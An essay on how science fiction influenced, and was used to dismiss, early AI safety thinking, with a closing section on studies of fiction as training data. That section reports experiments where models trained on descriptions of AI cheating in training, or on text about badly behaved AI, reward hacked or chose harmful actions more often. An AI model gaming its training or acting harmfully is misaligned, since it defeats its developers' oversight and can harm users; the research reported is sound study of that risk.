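Some researchers begin the history of their field with fiction. *FAI FAQ draft*, a draft history of the idea of Friendly AI, describes a story in which machines from Earth and from an alien world fight on until people are extinct, and Earth's machines inherit the solar system. It then discusses Asimov before Turing and Good. This shows that fiction came first, but not that the researchers got their ideas from it. Omohundro based his argument on the economic theory of rational choice. Only three of the 104 references in Bostrom's 2002 paper are to fiction: *Dr. Strangelove*, *On the Beach* and *Brave New World*. Fiction probably contributed most through old tales of wishes granted literally, which gave researchers ready examples of instructions that go wrong. Vinge was working out the same ideas in his stories and his essays, so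 it may be impossible to say whether his ideas came from fiction.

The evidence that fiction drew people into the field is thin but believable. According to a reader's comment on *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a history of work on the subject, Yudkowsky first met the idea of the Singularity through Vinge's *True Names*. The collection that contains this story also includes Vinge's own remarks on superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky later used fiction to teach, and from 2010 he published a long Harry Potter story about clear thinking. He told a sceptical interviewer, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* (Horgan), that "nonfiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience". But plenty of computer scientists read science fiction and never worried about a takeover. Without knowing whether safety researchers read more of it than their colleagues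 did, nobody can say how much difference it made.

There is more testimony that fiction made the concern look foolish. Joy had dismissed conscious robots as science fiction. Yudkowsky wrote that when he brought up advanced AI, the first response was a reference to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. Another comment on *AI Risk and Opportunity* asked for Vinge to be described as a professor of computer science, because people so often dismissed AI risk as "straight out of science fiction". Vinge was both a professor and a famous novelist, and readers might want to know both when deciding how much to trust him.

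These researchers all had some reason to blame films. A researcher whose argument fails to persuade would rather believe that listeners were thinking of *The Terminator* than that they had found a flaw. Some critics had thought about the arguments. In 2008 the psychologist Steven Pinker told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that being able to imagine a future is no evidence that it is likely, and pointed out that the jet packs and domed cities of his childhood had never arrived. Pinker was making nearly the same point against the Singularity that Yudkowsky made about fiction.

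The safety researchers could reply that resembling fiction does not make a claim true or false, and that critics should say which premise they reject. Some critics did. When Yudkowsky listed his premises for the economist Bryan Caplan, Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but complained that the jargon made it hard to tell what else he was agreeing to. *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, another critical article, published in *The New Atlantis*, quotes Yudkowsky's scorn for film villains at length. Critics who had read the arguments could tell them apart from *The Terminator*, which was harder for people who knew only the headlines.

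### Stories as training data

Yudkowsky's argument that a machine would not acquire human resentment by accident looks less secure now that developers train language models on human writing, including stories about HAL and Skynet. A model might learn from these stories how an AI is expected to behave, and researchers have begun to test this. In 2025 Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents that described AI systems cheating to earn high scores in training but gave no examples of the cheating. The model became more likely to cheat, although further training removed the worst of the behaviour. In 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. Extra text about badly behaved AI made the models choose harmful actions more often, while extra text about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45 to 9 percent. Kutasov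 and colleagues at Anthropic reported in "Teaching Claude Why" (May 2026) that older Claude models misbehaved less after training on stories of AIs behaving well, or on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. None of these experiments isolates the effect of famous films and novels such as *2001*, so their influence on the behaviour of real AI systems is still unknown.
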